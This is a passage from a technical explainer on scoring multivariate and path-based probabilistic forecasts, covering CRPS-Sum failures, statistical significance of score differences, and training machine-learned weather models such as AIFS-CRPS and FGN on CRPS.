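*CRPS-Sum* became popular in machine learning for scoring forecasts of several series at once, such as the exchange rates of several currencies. It adds up the series at each time step, applies CRPS to the sum and averages the results over the steps. Because it adds only across series, it tests whether the forecast captures how the series move together, but not how the steps of a path depend on each other.

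The sum can be right even when its parts are wrong. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on daily exchange rates for eight countries. It compared GP-Copula, then a leading neural forecasting model, with two forecasts that need no training. The first was the average of the eight latest rates plus a little random noise, used for every currency. The second was each currency's own latest rate plus random noise.

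| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Average of all latest rates, plus noise | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Own latest rate, plus noise | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

Forecasting the average of the eight latest exchange rates for every currency is absurd, and the CRPS of this forecast is 48 times that of GP-Copula. CRPS-Sum clearly fails in this case. The forecast beats GP-Copula on that score because eight copies of the average add up to the same sum as the eight latest rates.

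In the last row, the problem is GP-Copula's forecasts rather than CRPS-Sum. Repeating the latest rate, a standard baseline for exchange rates, beats the model on all three scores. Any of the three would have revealed this if the model's developers had included the baseline.

Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-Sum reacts strongly to wrong correlations when the true correlation is negative and hardly at all when it is positive. The formula for normal forecasts with the wrong spread explains why. If two series each have a variance of 1, a forecast that treats them as independent gives their sum a variance of 2. If the true correlation is −0.8, the series nearly cancel out and the true variance is 0.4, so the forecast is far too wide and its expected score is 23% higher than that of a forecast with the right correlation. If the true correlation is +0.8, the true variance is 3.6 and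 the expected score is only 2% higher. The same asymmetry applies to totals over time, so the CRPS of a total penalizes a forecast much more for missing a tendency for highs and lows to alternate than for missing moderate persistence.

### A spike at the wrong time

Path scores do not automatically solve the problem of timing. Suppose a quantity stays at 0 for five steps except for a spike of 10 at step 3. Three forecasters each submit a single path. The first path is flat at 0, the second has a spike of the right size one step late, and the third has the same spike two steps late.

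| Score | Flat path | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| CRPS, averaged over steps | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Energy score | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| CRPS of the total | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CRPS of the highest value | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| CRPS of the first step above 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The late spike has twice the squared error of the flat path. This is the double penalty from the storm example, and CRPS averaged over steps has it in full. The energy score takes a square root, which reduces the penalty to a factor of 1.41. None of the first four scores is better for a spike that is one step late than for one that is two steps late, because they compare values only at matching steps.

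The total and the highest value ignore timing, so both late forecasts score perfectly on them. Only the crossing time treats a small delay as a small error. (A path that never crosses the threshold counts as crossing at step 6, just after the forecast ends.) The right choice depends on the use. A reservoir manager may not care whether the rain falls on Tuesday or Wednesday, but the organiser of an outdoor event on Wednesday does.

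A forecaster who is unsure about the timing should submit paths with the spike at different steps. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* illustrates this with a person who takes exactly one shower each morning, at 6:00, 7:00 or 8:00. If the three times are equally likely and the shower uses 10 units of electricity, the expected scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Ensemble-mean RMSE | CRPS per step | Energy score |
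|---|---|---|---|
| One shower, at a random time (true) | 4.71 | 2.22 | 4.71 |
| One-in-three chance at each time, independently | 4.71 | 2.22 | 5.30 |
| Always at 7:00 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 9.43 |
| Never | 5.77 | 3.33 | 10.00 |

Forecasting no shower scores better on RMSE and CRPS than forecasting one at a fixed time. The fixed-time forecast scores slightly better on the energy score, but it would score worse there too if the shower had four possible times instead of three. The ensemble that represents the uncertainty in timing scores much better than either forecast.

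The independent forecast has the right chance of a shower at each time, so it gets the same step-by-step scores as the true distribution. But 30% of its mornings have no shower and 26% have two or three. Its energy score is 12% worse than the true distribution's. In the paper's simulation, which added random noise to every step, the energy score distinguished the true distribution from all seven wrong forecasts, while CRPS could not distinguish it from the one with independent peaks.

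### Building paths from marginal forecasts

These distinctions now matter in practice for time-series foundation models, because most of the leading ones output only marginal quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the models they surveyed gave only a single value or a standard type of distribution for each step. Such models can be ranked on benchmarks that use CRPS or quantile losses, but someone has to construct their paths before those can be scored.

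The usual tool is a *copula*, a rule for which ranks at one step go with which ranks at another. It can be combined with any marginals. Baron and colleagues use a simple version:

1. Measure the correlation ρ between neighbouring values in the history of the series.
2. Draw a path of standard normal values in which steps i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|, so that the link fades with distance.
3. Turn each value into a probability level. For example, 1.28 becomes 90%.
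4. Read off the model's forecast quantile at that level for that step.

In an AR(1) process, the correlation between steps fades as they get further apart, and ρ is the correlation between neighboring steps. A path that starts high tends to stay high when ρ is close to 1, while at ρ = 0 the steps are independent and the paths are jagged.

The alternative is to draw one step at a time from the model and feed each draw back in as if it had been observed, which takes a separate model run for every step of every path. On a collection of daily series, Baron and colleagues' method was faster than this by a factor of 3.7 for one foundation model, 72 for another and 100 for a third. Its variogram scores were similar or better, and its CRPS was better at longer horizons. They attribute the better CRPS to avoiding the errors that build up when a model's earlier draws are fed back in as data.

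In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured what such a rule contributes on its own. They took forecasts from three foundation models on 14 tasks, each with several related series, or channels. For every channel and step, they fixed a set of 100 values and changed only how the values were combined into paths, so the CRPS of every step stayed the same. The table shows the average improvement over independent pairing.

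| Dependence added | Energy score | Variogram score across time | Variogram score across channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 2.65% | 21.64% | 0.00% |
| Across channels | 0.02% | −0.02% | 4.71% |
| Both | 2.52% | 21.61% | 4.69% |

Adding dependence across time improved the relevant variogram score on all 14 datasets, and a fixed, high value of ρ achieved much of the gain without careful estimation. The energy score hardly changed, and adding links between channels barely affected it. This fits its weak response in the normal example. A table of energy scores alone would have hidden most of the difference between these ensembles.

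### A benchmark for whole paths

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues introduced both PathFM, a foundation model that generates complete paths, and fps-bench, a benchmark that scores them. The benchmark has 94 tasks and uses 32 paths per forecast. It combines six scores:

- the energy score of the path;
- the energy score of its starting value and step-to-step changes;
- the variogram score of order 0.5;
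- the CRPS of the total;
- the CRPS of the highest value;
- the CRPS of the first step at which the path exceeds its recent maximum.

For each task and score, the model's result is divided by that of a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier. The overall score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. A higher overall score is better, and 0 means no improvement on the naive forecast.

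Google's TimesFM-3 had the best step-by-step accuracy of the models compared. But it outputs only quantiles, so its path score depended heavily on how Yao and colleagues turned the quantiles into paths.

| Model and construction of paths | Path score |
|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, same rank at every step | 0.467 |
| TimesFM-3, independent steps | 0.492 |
| TimesFM-3, AR(1) ranks | 0.534 |
| TimesFM-3, AR(1) ranks and extended tails | 0.545 |
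| PathFM, larger version | 0.546 |

The first three rows use the same marginal forecasts, so step-by-step scores can't explain the differences between them. The fourth row also extends the distributions beyond the outermost quantiles. With that construction, TimesFM-3 differs from PathFM by only 0.001, which is far from statistically significant. A strong marginal forecaster with a simple rule for linking the steps can therefore match a model that learned to produce whole paths.

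PathFM did learn useful dependence between steps that the simple AR(1) rule misses. Yao and colleagues also kept all of PathFM's values at every step and re-paired them, this time with 128 paths. The original paths scored 0.552, compared with 0.532 for AR(1) pairing and 0.467 for independent pairing, and both drops were statistically significant. The underlying loss was about 5% higher with AR(1) pairing and 19% higher with independent pairing. TimesFM-3 makes up for missing this dependence with better marginals.

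The overall score also conceals a split between the two models, which shows up in the separate scores.

| Score (improvement on seasonal naive) | PathFM, larger version | TimesFM-3, best construction |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Energy score of changes | 0.460 | 0.457 |
| Variogram score | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| CRPS of the total | 0.548 | 0.559 |
| CRPS of the highest value | 0.523 | 0.486 |
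| CRPS of the first crossing | 0.592 | 0.617 |

PathFM leads most clearly on the highest value, which matters for planning peak capacity. TimesFM-3 leads on totals and on the timing of the first crossing. Someone choosing between them would learn more from the row that matches their problem than from the average of all six.

The AR(1) rule needs enough history to estimate ρ. When Yao and colleagues gave both models only the latest 64 values of each series, PathFM led by 0.434 to 0.403, a statistically significant difference. With 8,192 values the gap shrank to 0.007 and was no longer significant.

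A model that produces whole paths can still produce poor ones. Toto-1.0, an older foundation model, samples its own paths in blocks, but it did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on step-to-step changes and on the highest value. Its overall path score was 0.246, half of TimesFM-3's score with independent steps.

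## How many outcomes does it take to tell two forecasters apart?

Suppose again that a quantity settles at +1 or −1 with equal probability. An honest forecaster gives each value a 50% chance and gets a CRPS of 0.5 either way. A gambler always forecasts +1 with certainty, which scores 0 if the quantity settles at +1 and 2 if it settles at −1. The gambler's expected score is 1, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's. But the gambler has a 50% chance of scoring better on any single outcome, which matters in contests that reward only first place.

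If k of n independent cases settle at −1, the gambler's total is 2k and the honest forecaster's is 0.5n, so the gambler is ahead when k is less than n/4. With ten cases, that means at most two −1s. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten outcomes, one has no −1s, ten have one and 45 have two, so the gambler is ahead with probability 56/1,024, or 5.5%.

| Independent cases | Chance that the gambler is ahead |
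|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 0.3% |

The number of cases needed depends on how large the average score difference is compared with its variation from case to case. The gambler's score minus the honest forecaster's is −0.5 or +1.5, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n = (1.96 × 1 / 0.5)² ≈ 15.

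The same formula gave about 1,500 cases for the rare jump, where the average lead was only a twentieth of the standard deviation.

A small lead can be easy to establish if it varies little from case to case. N(0,1) scores 0.602 whichever way the quantity settles, so the honest forecaster beats it by 0.102 every time. The normal curve that merges two peaks of width 0.5 scores worse than the true forecast by an average of 0.014 on CRPS. This difference has a standard deviation of about 0.052, so the lead reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 50 cases. With the log score, it would take about 33. Both counts assume exact formulas for the two forecasts, and random ensembles would add noise.

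### A long path can be a single outcome

When the quantity keeps its sign for 100 steps, the realised path contains 100 numbers but only one coin toss. If the toss comes up +1, the gambler beats the honest forecaster by 0.5 at every step. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would find 100 identical differences, calculate a standard error of zero and conclude with certainty that the gambler is better. Even over ten such paths, which contain 1,000 numbers, the gambler is ahead 5.5% of the time.

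Most real series fall somewhere between 100 separate outcomes and one. If r is the correlation between neighbouring score differences and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, N differences carry about as much information as

N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses this *effective sample size* to compare weather models. With r = 0.9, 100 differences count as about five. With weak correlation the loss is small: in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), 61 forecasts started six days apart had errors with a correlation of 0.08 and counted as 52.

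Overlapping forecasts create the same problem. Two ten-day forecasts issued on consecutive days share nine of their ten outcomes. If the correlation between their score differences is proportional to the number of shared days, it is 0.9 for forecasts issued one day apart, 0.8 for two days and zero for ten. The variance of the average is then ten times what it would be if the cases were independent, so 100 daily forecasts count as about ten independent ones.

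Correlation in time can greatly reduce the effective number of forecasts. *GraphCast* (2022) compared the machine-learned model of that name with ECMWF's physical model on 730 forecasts, two for each day of 2018. After a correction for this correlation, they counted as 16 to 501 independent forecasts, depending on the variable, height and lead time. The number was generally smallest at short lead times and high in the atmosphere. In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), 244 forecasts counted as 90 to 215 independent forecasts. GraphCast had a higher RMSE than the physical model in southern Brazil in July, but with only 61 forecasts for that month, the difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

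### Testing the score difference

A test should use the difference between two forecasters' scores in each case, because both usually do badly when the weather is hard to predict. Taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) examined 1,885 forecasts from ECMWF's model, started every 12 hours. The RMSE of five-day forecasts had a correlation of 0.76 between consecutive forecasts, while the difference in RMSE between two versions of the model had a correlation of only 0.15.

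One version lacked a satellite instrument that measures temperature. Its absence raised the five-day error in the height of the 500 hPa level by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%. The difference in error had a standard deviation of 1.76 metres across forecasts, so by the formula above, it takes about 370 forecasts for the average difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, even without allowing for correlation. Geer found that with 60 forecasts, two versions that differed only by tiny numerical disturbances could have average errors 1% apart.

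The usual test is the *Diebold–Mariano test*, published in 1995. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012), Francis Diebold describes its purpose as finding out whether the winner is "truly superior or merely lucky". Let dₜ be forecaster A's score minus forecaster B's in case t, and let d̄ be the average over n cases. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n].

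Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k cases apart. For forecasts h steps ahead, issued at every step, the sum stops at h − 1 because forecasts further apart don't overlap. Without the covariances, the denominator would be the ordinary standard error. Positive covariances enlarge it, so a run of similar differences counts as weaker evidence. If the forecasters are equally good and n is large, DM approximately follows N(0,1), and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

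The test works with CRPS, squared error or any path score. With few cases it rejects too easily, and *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which had just over 200 observations, uses a standard correction that multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n].

For ten-step forecasts this factor is 0.90 with 100 cases and 0.68 with 30.

The test assumes that the mean and autocovariances of the differences stay constant over time. Diebold recommends plotting the differences to check this. Strong dependence over time is a more serious problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test becomes less able to detect a real difference as the dependence grows. Beyond a certain point, it cannot detect one at all, and it too often indicates a difference between equally good forecasters.

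Block resampling avoids estimating each covariance. The analyst divides the forecast dates into blocks long enough to be nearly independent, such as weeks or months, and averages the score differences within each. The analyst then draws whole blocks at random with replacement, thousands of times, to see how much the overall average could vary by chance. In the 100-step example, each path would have to be one block.

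Dividing a short record into blocks shows how little evidence it contains. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) split a two-month trial of two weather ensembles into eight weeks and compared their scores week by week. If the two systems were equally good, a system chosen in advance would still win all eight weeks in one of every 256 such trials. Using longer blocks makes the scores less dependent on each other but leaves fewer blocks to compare.

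Testing many scores also makes false positives more likely. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Weather centres test many variables, regions and lead times at once, and Geer estimates that three forecast experiments together have about a one-in-two chance of a false result. When ECMWF repeated a set of experiments because of a compiler bug, a significant effect at day seven moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern.

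### Which errors can 30 outcomes reveal?

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often common scores would detect known faults. They compared a faulty forecast with the true distribution and calculated the *statistical power*, which is the probability that a test detects the fault when it allows false alarms 5% of the time. Let μ be the faulty forecast's average excess score and σ the standard deviation of that excess from case to case. For n independent outcomes, their normal approximation gives

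power = Φ(√n × μ/σ − 1.645).

For the gambler, μ/σ is 0.5, so the power is 47% with ten outcomes and 86% with 30. If a score cannot detect a fault, μ is zero and the power equals the 5% false-alarm rate.

The experiments varied the number of values in each path (d), the number of outcomes (n) and the number of sample paths per forecast (m). For several related series, d is the number of series times the number of steps. The values of d ranged from 16 to 4,096. The *region of reliability* of a score is the set of combinations of d, n and m for which its power reaches a chosen level, such as 80%.

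The benchmark has 19 kinds of fault. Eleven give the marginal distributions a wrong mean, spread or skewness, either in one value of the path or in all of them. Six add false correlations or leave out real ones. The last two merge two peaks into one or split one peak into two. Marcotte and colleagues set the size of every fault so that the log score, calculated from the exact densities, had 80% power with 30 outcomes. The benchmark therefore tests whether other scores can match the log score on faults that it can usually detect.

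The table shows each score's power from 30 outcomes, averaged over path lengths, with the best number of sample paths used at each length. Ranges cover two ways of computing a score. The *Dawid–Sebastiani score*, in the last column, uses only the forecast's means, variances and covariances, and is close to the log score when the distributions are normal.

| Fault in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
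|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for one value | 74–75% | 73–76% | 43% | 37% |
| Wrong mean for every value | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |
| Leaves out a correlation among all values | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| Adds a correlation among all values | 8–9% | 15–18% | 11% | 29% |
| Leaves out correlations within pairs | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Merges two peaks into one | 9% | 9–10% | 8% | 7% |

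CRPS and the energy score detect wrong means nearly as well as the log score does. No score comes close to 80% on missing correlations. CRPS averaged over steps cannot detect them at all, and its 8–9% instead of 5% probably comes from picking the best result across several numbers of sample paths. The Dawid–Sebastiani score does best, but it benefits from the data in these tests being normal. It also requires more sample paths than there are values in the path.

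By the formula, a score with 20% power at 30 outcomes needs about 290 outcomes to reach 80% power. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations.

In the merged-peaks test with 16 values, the true peaks are at +0.59 and −0.59 for every value, each with a standard deviation of 1. They overlap so much that every marginal distribution has a single peak. The two groups of paths are clearly separate only when you look at all 16 values together. This test is harder than one with a single quantity and two visible peaks.

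In their tests, a longer path made a fault easier to detect when all the values shared it. A fault in the mean of only one value had to be 0.91 standard deviations, however long the path was. When all the values shared the fault, 0.23 was enough with 16 values and 0.014 with 4,096, because the values were independent and each gave separate evidence of the fault.

Telling forecasters apart is harder on many real benchmarks than the table suggests, because those benchmarks have far fewer sample paths than values. With so few paths, the power of CRPS and the energy score to detect a wrong mean fell below 20%. Marcotte and colleagues list widely used datasets on which studies evaluated models with only five or seven forecast windows. For the electricity dataset, each forecast had 8,880 values and the usual evaluation used seven windows, although the data covered 5,790 time points.

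They also tested faults in a realistic forecast of solar power, with 9,864 values, 30 outcomes and 100 sample paths. They treated a trained model's distribution as the truth and calculated what each fault would cost an operator who must commit in advance to selling electricity.

- Removing all correlations cost 2.3% of profit. CRPS had 5% power to detect this, while the energy and variogram scores had nearly 100%.
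- Adding 0.05 to every value cost 5.1%. CRPS had nearly 100% power, the energy score less than 20% and the variogram score 5%.

None of these three scores detected both faults, but the log score, calculated from the model's exact densities, had nearly 100% power to detect each. For a third fault, multiplying every value by 1.05, CRPS had a power of 85% according to the paper's main text but 37% according to its appendix. On air-pollution and electricity data, the energy score's power to detect missing correlations was only about 35%. All of these figures are somewhat too high because the test reused the same sample paths from case to case.

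### How far do these results extend?

The low powers in the main benchmark are for faults that even the log score can barely detect. When Marcotte and colleagues increased the missing correlation in a 16-value path, every score except CRPS eventually reached 100% power with the same 30 outcomes. For correlations up to 0.4, the variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores were clearly more reliable than the energy score. A small test can therefore detect a badly wrong dependence structure, but finding no difference is poor evidence that the dependence is right. The benchmark also compares each faulty forecast with a perfect one. Telling two imperfect forecasters apart can take more outcomes, because their faults may partly offset each other in the score.

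Later papers broadly accept the finding about the energy score. *MVG-CRPS* (2024) says the score is good at detecting errors in the mean but less sensitive to wrong variances and correlations, and *Scoring rule nets* (2024) says the variogram score is usually better at evaluating errors in correlation. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) tests a newer path score on simulated vegetation and fire. When a simulation parameter was wrong, the new score rose much more sharply than the energy score, the variogram score or squared error. A sharper rise would reduce the number of outcomes needed only if the score's variation from case to case rose more slowly than the score itself.

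Some papers evaluate forecasts more thoroughly than others. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) reports energy and variogram scores along with Diebold–Mariano tests. *WIRED* (2026), on a method for forecasting several series at once, uses only eight start dates in its check on real stock indices and describes that check as intentionally modest.

The paper's larger test on artificial data shows why paired differences are useful. Two versions of the method had CRPS values of 0.00651 ± 0.00334 and 0.00652 ± 0.00340, which look impossible to tell apart. Their paired differences from the full method were 0.00000 ± 0.00001 and 0.00002 ± 0.00002. Pairing reduced the uncertainty more than a hundredfold, but the versions were still practically tied.

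### More members or more dates?

Anyone running a forecast experiment has to divide a limited number of model runs between members and start dates. Let A be the variance of the score difference between dates with unlimited members, and let B/M be the extra variance from using M random members. With n independent dates, the variance of the average difference is roughly

(A + B/M)/n.

Adding members reduces only the second term, while adding dates reduces both. With C runs in total, n = C/M and the variance is (AM + B)/C, which is lowest with as few members as possible. The table shows three ways to divide 400 runs between dates and members when A and B are both 1.

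| Members | Start dates | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.11 |

In *Ensemble size* (2017), Martin Leutbecher of ECMWF suggests that two to four members may be enough for standard tests of a new model version. This requires fair scores, because plain CRPS would mix the effect of the small ensemble with that of the model change. It also requires interchangeable members, which ECMWF's own ensemble did not fully have at the time. Leung and colleagues followed this approach when they chose four members and 30 start dates for their turbulence experiment.

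More dates help less if they are so close together that their score differences are correlated. Starting a forecast can also require a fixed amount of work, such as preparing the initial conditions. If that work takes as much compute as c model runs, the best number of members rises to about √(cB/A), which is four when c = 16 and A = B.

People who use the forecasts need more members than people who test them. Leutbecher points out in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that scores for tail quantiles depend considerably more on ensemble size than CRPS does. In the 2017 simulations, the score for the 98% quantile was 7% worse with 50 members than with infinitely many.

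A researcher who has used every available date can still improve the comparison by adding members, but this helps little once B/M is small compared with A. Further improvement then requires new outcomes.

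## What do forecasters learn to do when they are rewarded by each score?

Developers use scores to train neural networks as well as to grade them. The network makes a forecast, and a program scores it and then slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the score. Over hundreds of thousands of repetitions, the network learns to do whatever the score rewards. Researchers call a score used this way a *loss*. People in a forecasting contest also respond to their reward, but that reward may be a prize for first place instead of the score itself.

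### Squared error and fading weather maps

Many of the first successful machine-learned weather models, including GraphCast, were trained on squared error. They learned to output something close to the mean of the possible futures, which varies less than the weather does. Their forecasts lose more variation as lead time grows, and small features disappear first.

Suppose temperature along a line follows a sine wave of wavelength L. A forecaster knows the wave's shape, but their estimate of its position has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. Averaging over the possible positions multiplies the height of the wave by exp(−2π²s²/L²).

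| Uncertainty in position | Height left, 400 km wave | Height left, 2,000 km wave |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 73% | 99% |
| 100 km | 29% | 95% |
| 300 km | 0% | 64% |

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned model. Forecasts from the version trained on squared error lost more and more small-scale variation between day one and day ten. Ensembles of such models also tended to have too little spread.

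According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the operational single-forecast version of AIFS was still trained on squared error in August 2025. For ensembles, developers have moved to networks trained on CRPS and to *diffusion* models, which turn random noise into a weather map through many small corrections.

CRPS-trained networks are much faster than diffusion models because they need only one pass per forecast step. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, timed both kinds on the same type of chip. GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion model, took about 140 seconds for a 12-hour step, while their own CRPS-trained model took 3.3 seconds for a six-hour step.

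### How a network trains on CRPS

ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, which Lang and colleagues introduced in December 2024, trains as follows:

1. Two or four copies of the network, all with the same weights, start from the same past weather state.
2. Each copy receives its own random noise, which alters the calculations inside the network.
3. Each copy forecasts the weather six hours ahead, which gives a small ensemble.
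4. A program computes a version of CRPS for every variable at every grid point, using the recorded weather as the outcome, and takes a weighted average.
5. The weights change slightly to lower that average, and the process repeats with another date.

The first stage had 300,000 updates. In later stages the network ran on its own output for up to 12 steps, or three days.

With so few members, the choice between plain and fair CRPS greatly affects training. When the outcome lies between two members, fair CRPS is zero, so training moves neither member. Plain CRPS is a quarter of the distance between them, so training pulls them together. When the outcome lies above both, training on fair CRPS raises only the higher member, because the lower member's pull towards the outcome exactly cancels its push away from the higher one.

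The effect of plain CRPS on the learned distribution follows from its expected value at each threshold. Let G be the true cumulative distribution there and F the network's. With M independent members, the expected loss is

F(1 − G) + (1 − F)G − (1 − 1/M)F(1 − F).

This is lowest when

F = ½ + (G − ½)/(1 − 1/M),

cut off at 0 and 1. With two members, F = 2G − ½, which reaches 0 where G is 25% and 1 where G is 75%. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would never forecast a value outside the middle half of the true distribution. For a normal distribution, its spread would be only 38% of the correct one.

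| Loss | Members in training | Probability lost at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CRPS | 2 | 25% |
| Plain CRPS | 4 | 12.5% |
| Plain CRPS | 50 | 1% |
| Nearly fair CRPS, as in AIFS-CRPS | 2 | 1.25% |
| Nearly fair CRPS, as in AIFS-CRPS | 4 | 0.6% |
| Fair CRPS | Any number from 2 | 0% |

A person could cheat fair CRPS by submitting −1000 and +1000 every time, but these networks can't because each copy works from its own noise and has no information about the other copy's forecast. If each copy output −1000 or +1000 at random, both would output the same value half of the time, and the average loss would be about 500.

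Lang and colleagues still did not use the fully fair version because it has another weakness. If every member but one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without affecting the score. With an outcome of 7, the members 7, 7, 7 and 1000 have a fair CRPS of 0. Exact matches are more likely in training because the computers round numbers coarsely to save time. Lang and colleagues therefore used 95% fair CRPS and 5% plain CRPS, which gives those four members a loss of about 3.1.

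A network trained with CRPS can learn to predict distinct outcomes without merging them. *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* tested an oscillator that comes to rest at either +1 or −1. The CRPS-trained model produced paths to both resting points when started from the balance point between them. Five separately trained networks, each of which output a normal distribution, gave a combined forecast with one wide peak. The comparison used a single starting point, and the networks differed in the shapes they could produce as well as in their training.

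A network that can output only certain distribution shapes may also learn the wrong spread. Suppose outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal probability and the network can output only a normal distribution. It gets the best expected CRPS, 0.595, with a standard deviation of 1.20, although the true standard deviation is 1. N(0,1) has a slightly worse expected CRPS of 0.602.

### ECMWF's ensemble in use

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS-CRPS and ECMWF's physical ensemble, issued twice a day from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better on both CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE for most variables above the surface. Its maps also kept their fine detail throughout the forecast.

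It often did worse at the 100 hPa level and above. In the higher-resolution version, the loss weighted each level by its air pressure, so an error at 100 hPa counted a tenth as much as one at 1,000 hPa. Lang and colleagues believe this weighting caused the poor results high in the atmosphere.

The model went into operation as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's machine-learned forecasts typically had 5–15% lower errors than its physical ones at medium range. For precipitation the improvement was about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time. The machine-learned forecasts placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak.

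ECMWF also found that AIFS ENS had too much spread for a range of variables above the surface. This is likely because it starts from the same perturbed initial conditions as the physical ensemble, which has larger errors and so needs more spread. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought as much as 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little precipitation, especially AIFS ENS. The training score may not be the cause, because AIFS ENS also has a coarser grid, at about 30 km compared with 9 km for the physical ensemble.

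### Can training at single points produce coherent maps?

CRPS averaged over grid points doesn't test whether the values in a forecast are consistent with each other. Models that forecast one step at a time can still learn how the weather develops, because each training forecast starts from a known state. Suppose the first value is +1 in the earlier example of a quantity that keeps its sign. A network that gives +1 and −1 equal chances at the next step has a CRPS of 0.5, while one that keeps the sign has a CRPS of 0.

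Within one step, a CRPS computed separately at each place does not reward a network for linking the places correctly. Suppose two neighbouring towns are either both warm or both cold, with equal probability. A network that uses a separate coin toss for each town gets the best possible CRPS but forecasts mismatched towns half of the time. If one toss determines both, the network can learn to make the towns match every time or differ every time. Both solutions have the same CRPS, so only the design of the network can favour the right one.

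Google DeepMind's FGN relies on this kind of shared randomness. Alet, Price and colleagues trained it on fair CRPS with two members (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). A single set of 32 random numbers drives all the variation in a map of 87 million values, so the network can't vary each place independently. Alet and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to get every marginal right is therefore to learn how the places depend on each other, but they call this speculation and say it gives no guarantee.

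They compared FGN with GenCast, which trains on the joint distribution of the whole map, using 56-member forecasts for 2023.

| Measure | Average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Ensemble-mean RMSE | 5.8% |
| CRPS at single points | 6.5% |
| CRPS of regional averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of regional maximums | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed, from two separately forecast components | 4.8% |

Regional averages and maximums depend on how neighbouring points vary together, so these results are evidence that FGN learned useful spatial structure. But better forecasts at each point would also improve the regional scores, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from modelling that structure better. FGN also combines four networks, each about three times as large as GenCast. Size can't explain the whole result, though, because a smaller, single-network version still beat GenCast on almost every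 measure.

FGN's maps are not perfectly coherent. Some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid. Early versions of ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS similarly added false small-scale detail to smooth pressure maps, and the contour lines became wiggly at long lead times. Lang and colleagues fixed this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the predicted change.

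ECMWF launched the second version of AIFS on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It explained in its newsletter that it had replaced the ensemble's nearly fair CRPS loss with a "multi-scale" loss, which also made the earlier fix unnecessary.

Kossaifi and colleagues also found the point-by-point score insufficient, so they added a second CRPS term that compares how much the forecast and the real weather vary at each spatial scale. This term penalises maps that are too smooth or too rough, but not maps whose features are in the wrong places relative to each other.

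Their January 2026 study compared three ways of training the same basic network: CRPS, diffusion, and *stochastic interpolants*, a method related to diffusion that starts from the current weather state instead of pure noise. Each version made 56-member forecasts from 28 start dates in 2020. All three clearly beat ECMWF's physical ensemble. For surface winds, the CRPS improvement was close to 50% at the start and stayed above 10% for the first six days. Their scores were closer to GenCast's.

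| Training method | CRPS and ensemble-mean RMSE compared with GenCast |
|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | Better for about seven days, then no clear difference |
| Diffusion | About equal, but worse for the 500 hPa level |
| CRPS with the added term | Worse for the first two days, better around days 8 to 10 |

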